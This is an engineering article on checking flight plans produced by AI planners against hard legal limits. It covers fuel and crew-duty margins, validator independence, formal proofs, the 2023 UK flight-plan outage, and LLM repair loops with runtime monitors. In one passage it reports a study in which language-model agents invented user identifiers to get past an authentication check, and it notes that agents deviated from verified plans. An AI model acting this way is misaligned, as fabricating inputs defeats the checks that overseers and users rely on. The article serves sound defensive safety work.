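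A validator should enter "cannot decide" for any rule it lacks the data to check. ALPA's *FTDT Calculator* documents a program in which ALPA, a pilots' union, has coded the US duty rules. If the program has no time zone for an airport, it skips the checks there that depend on time zones. That seems reasonable for a pilot's phone, but if a validator skipped a check and reported no violations, the plan would appear to have passed. ALPA's program also substitutes the length of a rest period when a pilot has not reported the opportunity for sleep. A validator's record should mark any such substitute so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

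Even a simple input such as the parking time needs a careful definition. The FAA clarified in the Federal Register (2013) that the duty period starts at the scheduled reporting time, even if the pilot arrives late, and ends when the aircraft is parked and the same crew does not intend to move it again. The accepted plan has only two minutes to spare, so it would break the duty limit if these pilots had to move the aircraft to a hangar after the passengers left.

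### Why every check has to run again

Extra flying time $e$ appears in both the fuel and duty formulas, and delay $d$ appears in both the duty and zone formulas, so a change that improves one margin can reduce another. For Route B, where $e = 12$, the duty margin is $8 - d$ and the zone margin is $d - 25$. The duty limit allows a delay of at most 8 minutes, but the zone requires at least 25. No delay satisfies both, so the planner cannot fix Route B by trying other delays.

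Adding fuel to Route A could break other limits, even though $f$ appears in only one formula. If the fuel truck takes five minutes longer than planned, the aircraft parks at 20:33, which breaks the duty limit. The extra fuel could also take the aircraft over its maximum take-off weight, which a full validator would check. Flying faster would save time but burn more fuel.

A crew that reports at 07:30 has a separate limit of nine hours' flying in the duty period, and flight time begins when the aircraft first moves under its own power for the purpose of flight. According to the Federal Register, an hour spent at a holding spot counts as flight time if the aircraft taxied there, even if its engines are off while it waits, but not if a tug towed it there. The 30-minute delay to Route B could therefore put the crew over the nine-hour limit if the aircraft waits on the taxiway, even if the same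 wait at the gate would not.

The validator should rerun every check on each new version of a plan, since these checks take very little computing. Rerunning only the checks affected by a change would save computing time, but it would require a list of which inputs affect which checks. That list could contain mistakes, and someone would have to update it whenever a rule changed.

### Adding uncertainty

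So far, every input has been an exact number. In practice the parking time and the fuel burn are forecasts. Suppose that the errors in both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with standard deviations of 5 minutes and 100 kg. This means that about two-thirds of flights finish within 5 minutes of the planned time and within 100 kg of the planned fuel. The chance of missing a limit is then

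$$P(\text{breach}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, which standard tables list.

The accepted plan has a duty margin of 2 minutes, or 0.4 standard deviations, so the flight has about a 34% chance of parking after 20:30. The fuel margin is 80 kg, or 0.8 standard deviations, so the flight has about a 21% chance of burning more fuel than the plan allows.

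If the two errors were independent, the chance of missing at least one limit would be 48%. They probably aren't, because a headwind increases both flying time and fuel use. Depending on how the errors are related, the chance could be anywhere between 34% and 56%. With the assumed figures, five minutes of extra flying would burn 200 kg, twice the fuel error, so most of the timing error must come from delays on the ground, such as a late pushback or a wait for a gate. An airline would need to estimate the two errors together from its own flights.

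The bell curve also makes the plan look better than it is, because real delays tend to be lopsided. A flight can easily arrive 40 minutes late but hardly ever 40 minutes early.

### Fixed margins, worst cases and probability limits

A validator can allow for uncertainty by requiring the same margin on every flight. US rules for flights far from a diversion airport set a fixed margin for cargo fire suppression. For diversion times up to 180 minutes, the eCFR's § 121.633 requires the airline to subtract 15 minutes from the time the system lasts before deciding which airports are close enough. Fixed margins are easy to understand and test, but they don't adjust for how uncertain a particular flight is. An eight-minute margin would be ample on a short flight with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but would leave a 25% chance of parking late on a long flight with a standard deviation of 12 minutes.

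A worst-case bound requires the plan to pass for every error within a stated range. For the same kind of remote flight, § 121.624 requires acceptable weather at the diversion airport "from the earliest to the latest possible landing time". The guarantee is strong within the range but does not cover events beyond it. Someone has to choose the range, and a cautious choice can make ordinary flights impossible.

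A probability limit caps the chance of a breach at some level $\alpha$, so the required margin grows with the uncertainty:

$$m \ge z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$, $z$ is 1.645, so this flight would need margins of 8.2 minutes of duty time and 165 kg of fuel. The UK's statistical method for contingency fuel, which covers the excess burn on 99% of past flights, is a limit of this kind. The weakness of such limits is that they depend on a good estimate of $\sigma$. If the airline put the standard deviation at 4 minutes when it was really 5, the validator would require only 6.6 minutes, and the true risk would be about 9%.

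We can compare the drawbacks using 1,000 hypothetical plans that are all lawful on their forecasts, with duty margins spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes and the same 5-minute standard deviation. The worst-case rule here assumes an arrival 15 minutes late.

| Requirement | Margin needed | Plans rejected | Rejected plans that would have parked on time | Accepted plans that park late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
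| Forecast meets the limit | 0 min | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fixed margin | 5 min | 250 | 171 | 21 |
| 5% probability limit | 8.2 min | 411 | 317 | 5 |
| Worst case | 15 min | 750 | 650 | fewer than 1 |

The first five minutes of margin reject about two good plans for each late arrival they prevent. Raising the margin from 5 to 8.2 minutes rejects about nine good plans per late arrival prevented, and raising it from 8.2 to 15 rejects about 65. Strictly, every rejected plan in the table is a false rejection, because all 1,000 plans were forecast to meet the legal limit. The airline has to decide how many false rejections it will tolerate, and it may reasonably choose differently for duty hours than for fuel or closed airspace.

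If every flight has the same standard deviation, the three methods differ only in the size of the margin, and the fixed 5-minute margin is equivalent to a 16% probability limit. The choice of method matters when uncertainty varies between flights, as it does at any real airline.

Route A with 200 kg of extra fuel would fail all three requirements because it leaves only two minutes to spare before the crew's duty limit. Loading 285 kg extra instead would reduce the fuel risk to 5%, but the crew would still have a 34% chance of parking late.

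### Lawful at departure, late on arrival

The two risks in the accepted plan have different legal consequences. A flight that meets the domestic fuel rule at take-off does not break it if a headwind later makes it use part of the reserve. The 21% is the chance of using part of that reserve, not of running out of fuel. If the flight burned 180 kg more than planned, it would arrive 100 kg below the required amount but still have 2,700 kg in the tanks, enough for more than an hour of flying.

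The law on duty time already partly accounts for uncertainty. Under the FAA's 2013 clarification in the Federal Register, the crew and airline can use the extension for problems that arise in the air only if they had a "reasonable expectation" before take-off that the flight would finish within the limit. In the FAA's example, an airline that sends a flight towards a typhoon, fully expecting it to divert and overrun, cannot use this extension.

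The FAA gave no percentage. A plan with a 66% chance of parking on time probably meets the test on one evening, but an airline that accepted two-minute margins every day would find its expectation harder to defend. The airline should agree on a figure with its lawyers and inspectors, and the validator should record the estimated probability beside the margin.

Pilots are also limited to one long extension between 30-hour rests. According to the same clarification, a second overrun of more than 30 minutes breaks the rules even if its cause was unexpected and arose after take-off. The FAA "strongly recommends" adding buffers to the schedule of a pilot who has used the extension, so the validator could require a larger margin for that pilot than for a colleague on the same flight.

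Route B with a 30-minute delay is a different case, because everyone knows before take-off that the flight will park 22 minutes late. If the storm was unforeseen, the captain and airline could agree to an extension before take-off. An extension of 22 minutes would not use up the one long extension each pilot has.

The validator cannot decide whether the storm counts as unforeseen. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation Extensions* (2026), a notice to its inspectors, quotes a definition that includes "unforecast weather". In the notice's example, an airline failed to check weather reports that clearly showed a severe storm. The storm was unforeseen, but the failure to foresee it was within the airline's control, so the airline must take corrective action within 30 days. Inspectors may also examine whether the airline could have avoided the extension by changing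 the crew. An airline can answer these questions more easily if the validator has stored the weather forecast it used and the time the forecast was issued.

### When a verdict expires

A verdict is valid only while its inputs are, and the margins show how far some of them can change. The accepted plan allows a two-minute delay and the loss of 80 kg of fuel before take-off. The validator can turn these margins into conditions for the crew, who must take off by 17:52 with at least 8,720 kg of fuel on board. If a queue at the runway holds the aircraft until 17:53, the acceptance expires, and the crew needs an extension or a new plan before taking off.

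Other inputs change without warning, so the validator also has to recheck plans at intervals. Lalor describes how EUROCONTROL re-evaluates each new-format flight plan every 30 minutes, starting 12 hours before the aircraft is due to leave the gate, and notifies the airline if the status changes. EUROCONTROL also gives plans a revalidation status of compliant, advisory or suspended. Checking every 30 minutes is suitable for finding new airspace restrictions hours ahead, but far too infrequent for a plan with two minutes to spare.

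Events such as a new closure, a revised forecast, a change of crew or a new aircraft weight should trigger an immediate recheck, whatever the schedule. The exceptions in a South African airline rule, reproduced on acts.co.za, are a useful starting list: a delay of more than four hours, a change of crew member, a duty overrun, a malfunction, and a diversion to an airport outside the planned itinerary.

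US law sets some expiry times. Under the eCFR's § 121.593, a domestic flight that stops at an intermediate airport for more than an hour needs a new authorisation from a dispatcher before it continues. De-icing fluid protects an aircraft for a limited "holdover time". After the longest holdover time in the airline's tables, the crew may take off only if ground staff de-ice the aircraft again or an approved check finds the wings and other critical surfaces clear. One type of check must take place within five minutes before take-off begins. A validator can store these times with its verdict and withdraw its acceptance when the earliest one passes.

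A rejection can also become out of date. If the authority reopened the restricted zone at 19:00 instead of 19:30, Route B would pass every check without a delay, with 120 kg and 8 minutes to spare. Those margins are better than the accepted plan's, and Route B needs no extra fuel. The validator should therefore keep recently rejected plans and recheck them when the input that caused the rejection changes.

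In flight, a reroute also expires once the aircraft passes the point where the new route leaves the current one. The aircraft can then no longer fly the route that the validator checked, so the planner has to propose another from the aircraft's new position.

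## Making the validator independent and correct

The verdicts on the invented flight were reliable only if the program and data behind them were correct. If the planner and validator had both read the same wrong fuel weight, the validator would have accepted an unlawful plan and recorded a comfortable margin. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats both the planner and the check. A validator should be independent, meaning that it rarely goes wrong for the same reason as the planner, and correct, meaning that its own rules and code contain no mistakes.

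### How much a shared fault matters

Suppose the planner breaks a hard constraint in 1 plan in 100, and the validator misses 1 in 1,000 of these violations. If the validator's misses are unrelated to the cause of the planner's errors, the two rates multiply, and 1 plan in 100,000 breaks a hard constraint and is still accepted.

Now suppose that 5% of the planner's errors come from a data feed that the validator also reads. The validator misses all of these, because the plans are lawful according to its data. If $p$ is the planner's error rate, $c$ the share of errors with a common cause and $m$ the validator's miss rate for the rest, then

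$$P(\text{bad plan accepted}) = p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,m\,] = 0.01\,[\,0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001\,] \approx 0.0005$$

This is about 5 in 10,000, or fifty times worse. An airline with 1,500 flights a day and one plan per flight would accept an average of about three bad plans every four days, instead of about one every two months.

The formula also helps an airline decide where to spend money. Making the validator ten times better at catching ordinary errors would reduce undetected errors by less than 2%, while halving the share of errors that come from the common feed would reduce them by almost half. Ordinary testing can hide this problem, because testers who plant errors in plans but leave the feed intact will measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and never see the 5% of errors that come from the feed.

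### What the planner and validator can share

Independence has several parts, and an airline can buy some of them without the others.

| Part to separate | Shared fault this removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A bug in a common library, such as one that mishandles flights crossing midnight | Writing and maintaining the same functions twice |
| Team | Assumptions that one group of programmers brings to both programs | A second group that knows aviation |
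| Rule interpretation | A misreading of the law, such as using the wrong time zone for a duty limit | A second expert reading of every rule, and time to settle disagreements |
| Aircraft-performance model | An underestimate of fuel burn or time | A second model, and false rejections where the two disagree |
| Data feeds | A missing closure or a wrong weight | A second supplier, if one exists, and staff to resolve conflicts |
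| Computing platform | A crash, a power cut or a planner that uses up the validator's memory | Extra hardware |

A separate platform is usually the cheapest of these, but it protects only against breakdowns. Separate code costs much more. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) asked why NATS, the company that controls en-route traffic over the UK, ran the same flight-plan software on its main and backup systems. NATS cited the cost of developing, integrating and assuring a second version. It pays for different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that did the same for flight plans.

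Rule interpretation is easy to overlook, especially if engineers use a language model to turn the law into formulas. Dantas and colleagues report that on a benchmark outside aviation, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although the output was usually valid code. One benchmark is limited evidence, but the error rate is high enough that a person should check every formula. If the planner and validator used the same model's translation, they would also share its mistakes.

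A safer method is to have two people independently code each rule from the legal text, run both versions on thousands of plans and send every disagreement to a specialist. For US duty limits, the pilots' union's calculator already provides a second interpretation, from an organisation whose interests differ from an airline's.

Data feeds are the hardest part to separate because some data has only one official source. Two subscriptions to the same list of closures protect against a failed connection but not against an error in the list. The validator can instead compare the data with other evidence. For example, it can check the fuel weight in the database against the aircraft's gauges and the fuel truck's receipt, or the planned take-off weight against past flights on the route.

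### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programmers who work separately make unrelated errors. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

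Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures would produce, and on two of those cases eight failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry, which also matters for checking restricted zones. For instance, several programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers.

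The programmers were students and all used the same specification, so experienced teams who each read the law for themselves might do better. Having several versions still helped, since most failures affected only one program. But the experiment shows that having separate teams is not enough to justify multiplying two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had already explained how this can happen: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1 plan in 100 is hard, perhaps because the flight crosses midnight and two time zones. The planner errs on half of the hard plans and 1 in 200 of the others, so its overall error rate is still about 1 in 100. The validator would miss a violation in 1 in 20 hard plans and 1 in 2,000 of the others,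 or about 1 in 1,000 overall. The rate of accepted bad plans is then

$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \;+\; 0.99 \times 0.005 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.00025$$

This is 25 times the 1 in 100,000 given by multiplying the two programs' average failure rates, even though the programs share no code, staff or data. An airline can detect this by measuring the validator's miss rate on the planner's own mistakes, which in this example would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

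### Pairing a complex planner with a simple check

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) deals with systems that have a complex channel and a much simpler one, and that fail only if both channels fail. An example is a nuclear reactor with two separate ways of shutting down. The paper multiplies the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. Using this probability instead of the simple channel's failure rate avoids the assumption that the channels fail independently.

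To apply this to a planner and validator, let $p$ be the chance that the planner breaks a constraint on a randomly chosen plan. Let $q$ be the chance that the validator is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one bad plan it would accept. If the validator is perfect, no bad plan gets through. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it misses every violation. The validator either has a fault or doesn't from its first day in service, and this has no effect on how often the planner errs. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

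$$P(\text{bad plan accepted}) \le p\,q$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in 100, at most 1 plan in 10,000 is bad and accepted. This bound is weaker than 1 in 100,000, but it holds even if the planner and validator tend to fail on the same plans, because it assumes that an imperfect validator accepts every bad plan.

The result does require that doubts about $p$ and $q$ be unrelated. If both teams might have misread the same rule, they are not. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability $C$ that both channels fail for a common reason:

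$$P(\text{bad plan accepted}) \le C + (1-C)\,p\,q$$

If $C$ is only 1 in 1,000, the bound rises to 11 in 10,000, and $C$ accounts for almost all of it. $C$ should also include errors in a shared data feed, since even perfect code cannot account for a closure that the feed omits.

Nobody can measure $q$ directly, so engineers have to judge it from how the validator was designed, tested and proved. A 99% chance of perfection might be defensible for a few hundred lines of code that compare numbers with limits, but not for a large learned planner. The bound also doesn't cover false rejections, so a validator that rejected everything would satisfy it.

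### Showing that the code is correct

*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA that Rushby co-wrote, explains why this kind of evidence is hard to get for a learned planner. Engineers often have to treat a machine-learning module as a black box, and they usually chose machine learning because they could not write the desired behaviour as explainable logic. Hard constraints are easier to work with because legislators have already written them down.

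The first step is to keep the validator small. It needs arithmetic, tables and geometry, but does not need to search for or rank routes. Displays, reports and company preferences can go in other programs, so that changing a screen cannot break the fuel check.

Testers should then work out the expected answers from the legal text without looking at the code. For each limit, they need plans exactly on it, just inside it and just outside it. For each exception, they need a plan that meets all the conditions and others that each fail one.

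Some rules are small enough to test completely. The US duty table has seven columns for the number of flights, a start time can be any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, and a pilot either is or isn't acclimated. That makes 20,160 combinations, which a computer can test in seconds. The limit on flying hours in 365 days can't be tested completely, because a year of flights can be arranged in too many ways to try them all.

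A formal proof can show that the validator meets its specification for every possible input. Engineers write the specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and software called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof.

Researchers in automated planning have done this for a general plan validator. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the standard tool, which has not been proved correct. The tool reads a description of the possible actions, a starting state, a goal and a plan, and then steps through the plan. At each step it checks that the action's conditions hold and updates the state, and at the end it checks the goal. For example, if an action in a flight plan is to fly one leg, the tool might check that there is enough fuel for the leg, then reduce the fuel and move the aircraft in its record of the state. The organisers of the International Planning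 Competition have used VAL to check entrants' plans, so an error in VAL could affect the results.

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) gives a short mathematical definition of a valid plan in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. It also presents a faster program, with a proof that the program follows the definition. A reviewer who trusts the proof assistant can concentrate on the definition, which is much easier to read than the program. Classical planning does not represent time, so this validator could not check a duty period or a temporary closure. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the approach to actions with durations.

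NASA's work is closer to flight operations. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues (2015) presented *DAIDALUS*, which predicts whether a drone will come too close to other aircraft and suggests manoeuvres to avoid this. They proved its core algorithms correct in another proof assistant, PVS, and the US standards body RTCA included the software as a reference in its standard for such systems. The proofs cover the mathematics of the predicted paths, but they don't rule out the other pilot turning off the predicted path.

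A program may also contain errors even when its mathematics has been proved correct, because computers round numbers. In *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, Moscato, Titolo and colleagues (2019) studied the basic test for a closed zone, which checks whether a point lies inside a polygon. Rounding can make an ordinary program take the wrong branch and give a wrong answer, even for a point far from the boundary. Their version warns whenever rounding might have changed the result, and they proved that its other answers are right. A validator could treat the warning as "cannot decide".

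These proofs are worth the effort for a core that rarely changes, such as the zone test or the rolling count of flying hours. For airspace restrictions, engineers can prove that the program applying them is correct and check each new restriction as data.

### Two checks already in use

Europe has separated route planning from route checking for decades. Airlines plan with commercial software from several companies, then file each plan with EUROCONTROL's central system, IFPS. IFPS checks the plan's format, route and equipment, and it alone distributes flight plans to the participating countries' control centres. Its code, staff and computers are separate from the airline's. It does not check whether the aircraft has enough fuel or the crew has enough hours, so it covers only part of what a validator for an AI planner would need to check.

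The data is less independent, because airlines and EUROCONTROL work from the same published restrictions. This is unavoidable, since only one version is legally in force, but an error in that version affects everyone.

The European arrangement also shows a drawback of using a separate performance model. EUROCONTROL has traditionally estimated each flight's climb and descent from its own aircraft data. If its estimate puts an aircraft in a restricted sector, but the airline's more detailed model shows the aircraft staying clear, IFPS may reject a lawful plan. The new flight-plan format lets airlines send their own calculated trajectory, which should reduce these false rejections. But it also makes EUROCONTROL more likely to repeat any errors in an airline's model.

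Crew scheduling uses a weaker kind of separation. *Airline Crew Rostering* (Kohl and Karisch, 2004) describes a system from Carmen Systems, a Swedish software company. Airlines wrote their legal and union rules outside the optimiser, in a language called Rave. The optimiser proposed a roster and the rule engine checked whether it was legal. Staff could therefore change a rule without changing the optimiser, and could use the same engine to check rosters edited by hand.

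Using one rule engine for both the optimiser and the validator makes the rules easier to maintain and inspect, but it leaves only one interpretation of them. If a programmer codes a rest rule as nine hours instead of ten, the optimiser will use the shorter rests wherever they save money, and the validator will accept them all. Optimisers are particularly good at finding such errors because they try so many rosters. An airline that relies on one rule engine should at least check a sample of finished rosters with a program that someone else wrote.

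### The UK failure of 28 August 2023

One flight plan stopped automatic flight-plan processing in the UK for nearly six hours on a busy public holiday. The program that failed was a translator, not a validator. It took plans from IFPS, extracted the part of each route in UK airspace and passed it to the controllers' system. But it had to judge whether its result made sense, and it had a backup, so its failure is instructive for anyone building a validator. The CAA panel's report gives the sequence:

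1. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan met the international rules.
2. IFPS converted the plan to the European format, added extra waypoints and sent it to the UK.
3. At 08:32 the UK program found where the flight would enter UK airspace and began looking for the exit. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, so it correctly passed over two that IFPS had added.
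4. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program recognised that this was impossible, raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that bad data would not reach controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected too. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

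The backup had its own power supply, data connection and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup's main purpose was to cover hardware failures. It would probably have handled a hardware failure well.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the program handled about 800 in a busy hour. Engineers restarted the software and later the hardware, but the messaging system kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and sent it again each time. According to NATS, the error log did not identify the plan. NATS first called the supplier after four hours, and the supplier's engineers isolated the plan about 20 minutes later. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, although NATS found no resulting safety incidents.

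NATS's design document correctly required the program to ignore any matching waypoint that came before the UK entry point, but the supplier left this step out of the code by mistake. NATS argues that the failure needed six unusual conditions at once, which nobody could reasonably have predicted, and that the system had processed over 15 million plans without this failure. The panel replied that it would have expected tests of the specification to find the missing code.

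The panel has the better argument because testers needed only one test of one written step, using a route with a repeated waypoint name. They did not have to foresee a flight over Devil's Lake. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another waypoint.

The 15 million plans are also weaker evidence than they seem. Even with no failures in that many plans, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 5 million, at 95% confidence. At about three million plans a year, that would mean a shutdown every 20 months on average.

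In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original 2018 version of the software would have handled the plan. That version had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical result, sent the plan to a person and carried on with the others. NATS had not known about this check, and the supplier left it out when rewriting the software in 2021. The CAA had audited neither version because it considered the safety risk low. A validator's owner can guard against losing checks in this way by keeping a test for every check in the code, including those nobody requested, and running all the tests after each rewrite.

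NATS defended the shutdown on the grounds that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, and that skipping a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The panel still concluded that the software should have been designed to set the plan aside, and the supplier agreed with hindsight that the backup should not have received it. A validator should return "cannot decide" for the plan that caused the error and continue with the rest. It should stop completely only if several plans fail in the same way within a short time.

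### When the data supply fails

Two nationwide ground stops in the United States began with failures in systems that supply data. In January 2023 the FAA halted departures after its system for distributing NOTAMs failed. NewsChannel 5's *Thousands of Middle TN travelers delayed* reported 9,585 delayed flights by late afternoon. The FAA later found that contract workers had accidentally deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). The workers had been trying to synchronise the main database with its backup, according to the FAA's preliminary review. Synchronisation keeps a backup current, but it can also let one mistake damage both copies.

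If a planner and validator share a NOTAM feed and it fails, both stop receiving new closures and may keep using the last list they received. An empty reply is just as dangerous, because it could mean that there are no closures or that the database is broken. The feed should therefore send a regular signal with the time and the number of active notices, even when nothing has changed. If the signal stops or the number suddenly drops, the validator should return "cannot decide" for every rule that depends on the feed.

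The stop on 13 November 2026 affected the data that controllers use during flights. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Older equipment had become unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres. Controllers used the radar and radio that still worked to land the flights safely.

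The trouble followed routine work to replace copper lines with fibre. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that work at a site in Arkansas appeared to trigger problems in Texas, where equipment had been replaced three weeks earlier. Technicians blocked both sites and, as a precaution, switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reports that the contractor later blamed incompatible routers for flooding the network. The maker of SMART, the FAA's AI scheduling tool, said that neither the tool nor its connection to FAA systems was involved.

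A validator for a controller's tool would have lost reliable aircraft positions in that failure, and so would the planner. Running the two on separate computers would not have helped, since both would have received their data through the same network.

Two network connections can fail together. In September 2025 an outage stopped flights at both main Dallas airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that, according to American Airlines' chief operating officer, the FAA traced the outage to two cut fibre-optic cables, which affected both the primary and secondary data paths. The FAA also said its contractor, L3Harris, had failed to make sure the backup arrangements worked. An airline that pays for two feeds should find out which cables, buildings and suppliers each one uses, and should regularly disconnect one feed to check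 that the validator keeps working.

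## Sending a rejected plan back to the planner

Even a validator with sound code and working data feeds will reject some plans, and the flight then needs a new plan. Usually the system sends the reasons for the rejection back to the planner, which changes the plan and resubmits it. Engineers call this a repair loop. It can fix a plan that needs only a small change, but each resubmission is another chance for a bad plan to get past the validator.

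### One round of the loop

1. The planner submits a plan with an identifier and a version number.
2. The validator runs every check, even after one has failed.
3. If the plan fails, the validator returns the code of each broken rule, the part of the plan that broke it, the inputs it used and the margin for every rule, including those that passed.
4. The planner changes the plan and submits it as a new version.
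5. The validator runs every check again on the new version.
6. The loop stops when a plan passes, when the rounds or the time run out, or when a check returns "cannot decide" and a person has to take over.

Route B on the invented flight shows why the message should include all the margins. If it reported only that the zone was closed for another 25 minutes, the planner would delay take-off, and the new plan would break the duty limit. If the second message then reported only the duty limit, the planner might remove the delay and return to the original plan. If the first message also included the duty margin of 8 minutes, it would be clear at once that no delay could work.

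Naming the broken rule may not be enough for the planner to repair the plan. Tabrizian and colleagues give an example in which a language model had to route an air taxi around a no-fly zone. The model placed a waypoint just south of the zone's south-west corner, then routed the taxi straight to the destination, across the zone. The review named the zone and marked the route invalid. The printed coordinates show that the second leg passed about 4 km north of the zone's south-east corner, when it needed to pass south of that corner. They also show that adding one waypoint at 32.62° N, 97.26° W would have kept the route clear of all four zones in the test. A message that gave the leg and the distance would have pointed towards that repair.

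The designers also have to decide what the planner may change. Route, altitude, speed, take-off time, fuel load and alternate airports are reasonable choices. The planner must not alter the list of closures, the time the crew reported for duty or the record of who has approved an exception. The validator should fetch these from their original source and ignore the planner's copy. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which some language-model agents handling customer transactions invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check.

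*Soteria* has a type of rule that guards against this. For airline refunds, the amount paid must come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so an agent cannot make up a figure. A flight validator could similarly require the figure for fuel on board to come from the aircraft's own records.

### LLM-Modulo and its successors

Language models made the repair loop attractive because they can read a rejection message and rewrite a plan in response. In *Self-Refine*, a 2023 system, a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it. Dantas and colleagues report that this improved results by about 20%, but the model could still miss its own mistakes.

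*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes having a language model generate a plan and a set of separate critics test it. The critics for hard constraints can be ordinary programs, such as the plan validator VAL. Other critics judge style or preference and may themselves be language models. A controller gathers the criticisms into a new prompt, and the loop repeats until a plan passes. A plan that passes is as reliable as the critics, even if the language model is a poor planner, but the design does not guarantee that any plan will pass.

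Systems from 2026 keep this division of labour in different forms. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a planner for military missions in which language models choose routes, estimate risks and schedule actions such as weapon launches. A rule-based validator then checks resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If plan $P^{(r)}$ fails in round $r$, the next plan is

$$P^{(r+1)} = \Phi\big(P^{(r)}, \Delta e^{(r)}\big)$$

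where $\Delta e^{(r)}$ is the list of violations and $\Phi$ is the planner. The formula includes only the latest plan and its violations, so nothing in it stops the planner from returning to a plan that failed two rounds earlier.

| System | Check on hard limits | After a rejection | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAMe (Tabrizian and colleagues) | Geometric program; a language model judges preferences only | Stores the verdict to guide later plans | Invented no-fly zones around Dallas–Fort Worth |
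| IFPV (Huang and colleagues) | Rule-based program | Repairs the plan locally; no stated limit on rounds | Two-dimensional combat simulator |
| *Soteria* | Dafny, an automatic program verifier, followed by a runtime monitor | Returns an error report; up to eight retries | 207 simulated tasks in airline bookings, retail orders and office software |

All three use a deterministic program for the hard limits, and none of the tests used operational data. The airline tasks in *Soteria* are customer-service requests, such as cancelling a booking, and a language model simulated the customer.

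### How much repair adds

Huang and colleagues report that their full system succeeded in 86% of simulated missions, compared with 72% for a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33. They removed the route-finding, risk-assessment and scheduling stages one at a time to see which mattered, but they did not remove the validator, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from repair.

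The air-taxi results also don't clearly show that repair works. One model, o3-mini, produced valid routes 79.6% of the time alone, 79.1% with a memory of earlier plans, and 88.9% with both the memory and the reviewing "coach". Tabrizian and colleagues mention "coach-driven revisions", but their published algorithm has no revision step and returns the route whatever the coach's verdict. The gain may come from showing the planner reviews of past routes for the same airspace, which is useful but does not help the flight whose plan has just failed.

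*Soteria* gives the clearest measurement because its experiment adds one component at a time. Without verification, GPT-5.4-mini broke no rules in 74% of the airline tasks, whether or not it completed them. Verification and repair raised this to 80%, and adding the runtime monitor raised it to 100%. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification and repair added only two percentage points. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini completed without breaking any rules rose from 44% to 46% with verification and repair, and to 60% with every component. Checking the plan did little on its own because some plans never passed and the agent could deviate from those that did. A flight crew normally flies the cleared route, so deviations from the plan may matter less in aviation.

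With every component running, the four models broke no rules in any of the 207 tasks, while the best competing method followed the rules in 93% of one set. But the researchers corrected wrongly coded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the perfect score partly reflects rules fitted to the test. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the office tasks with no safeguards, but broke at least one rule in more than half of those. With all the safeguards, it completed 18.6% and broke none. The safeguards also raised the average cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3 cents to 12.5.

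Most other systems don't attempt repair. Dantas and colleagues found that enforcement systems generally block an unsafe action or abort the task. The one exception they name, Agent-C, replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones, but only one at a time. None of the systems they reviewed produces a lawful replacement for a whole section of a plan. *Soteria*, which is not among their 38 studies, partly fills this gap by letting the agent look up the remaining steps of the verified plan after its monitor blocks an action.

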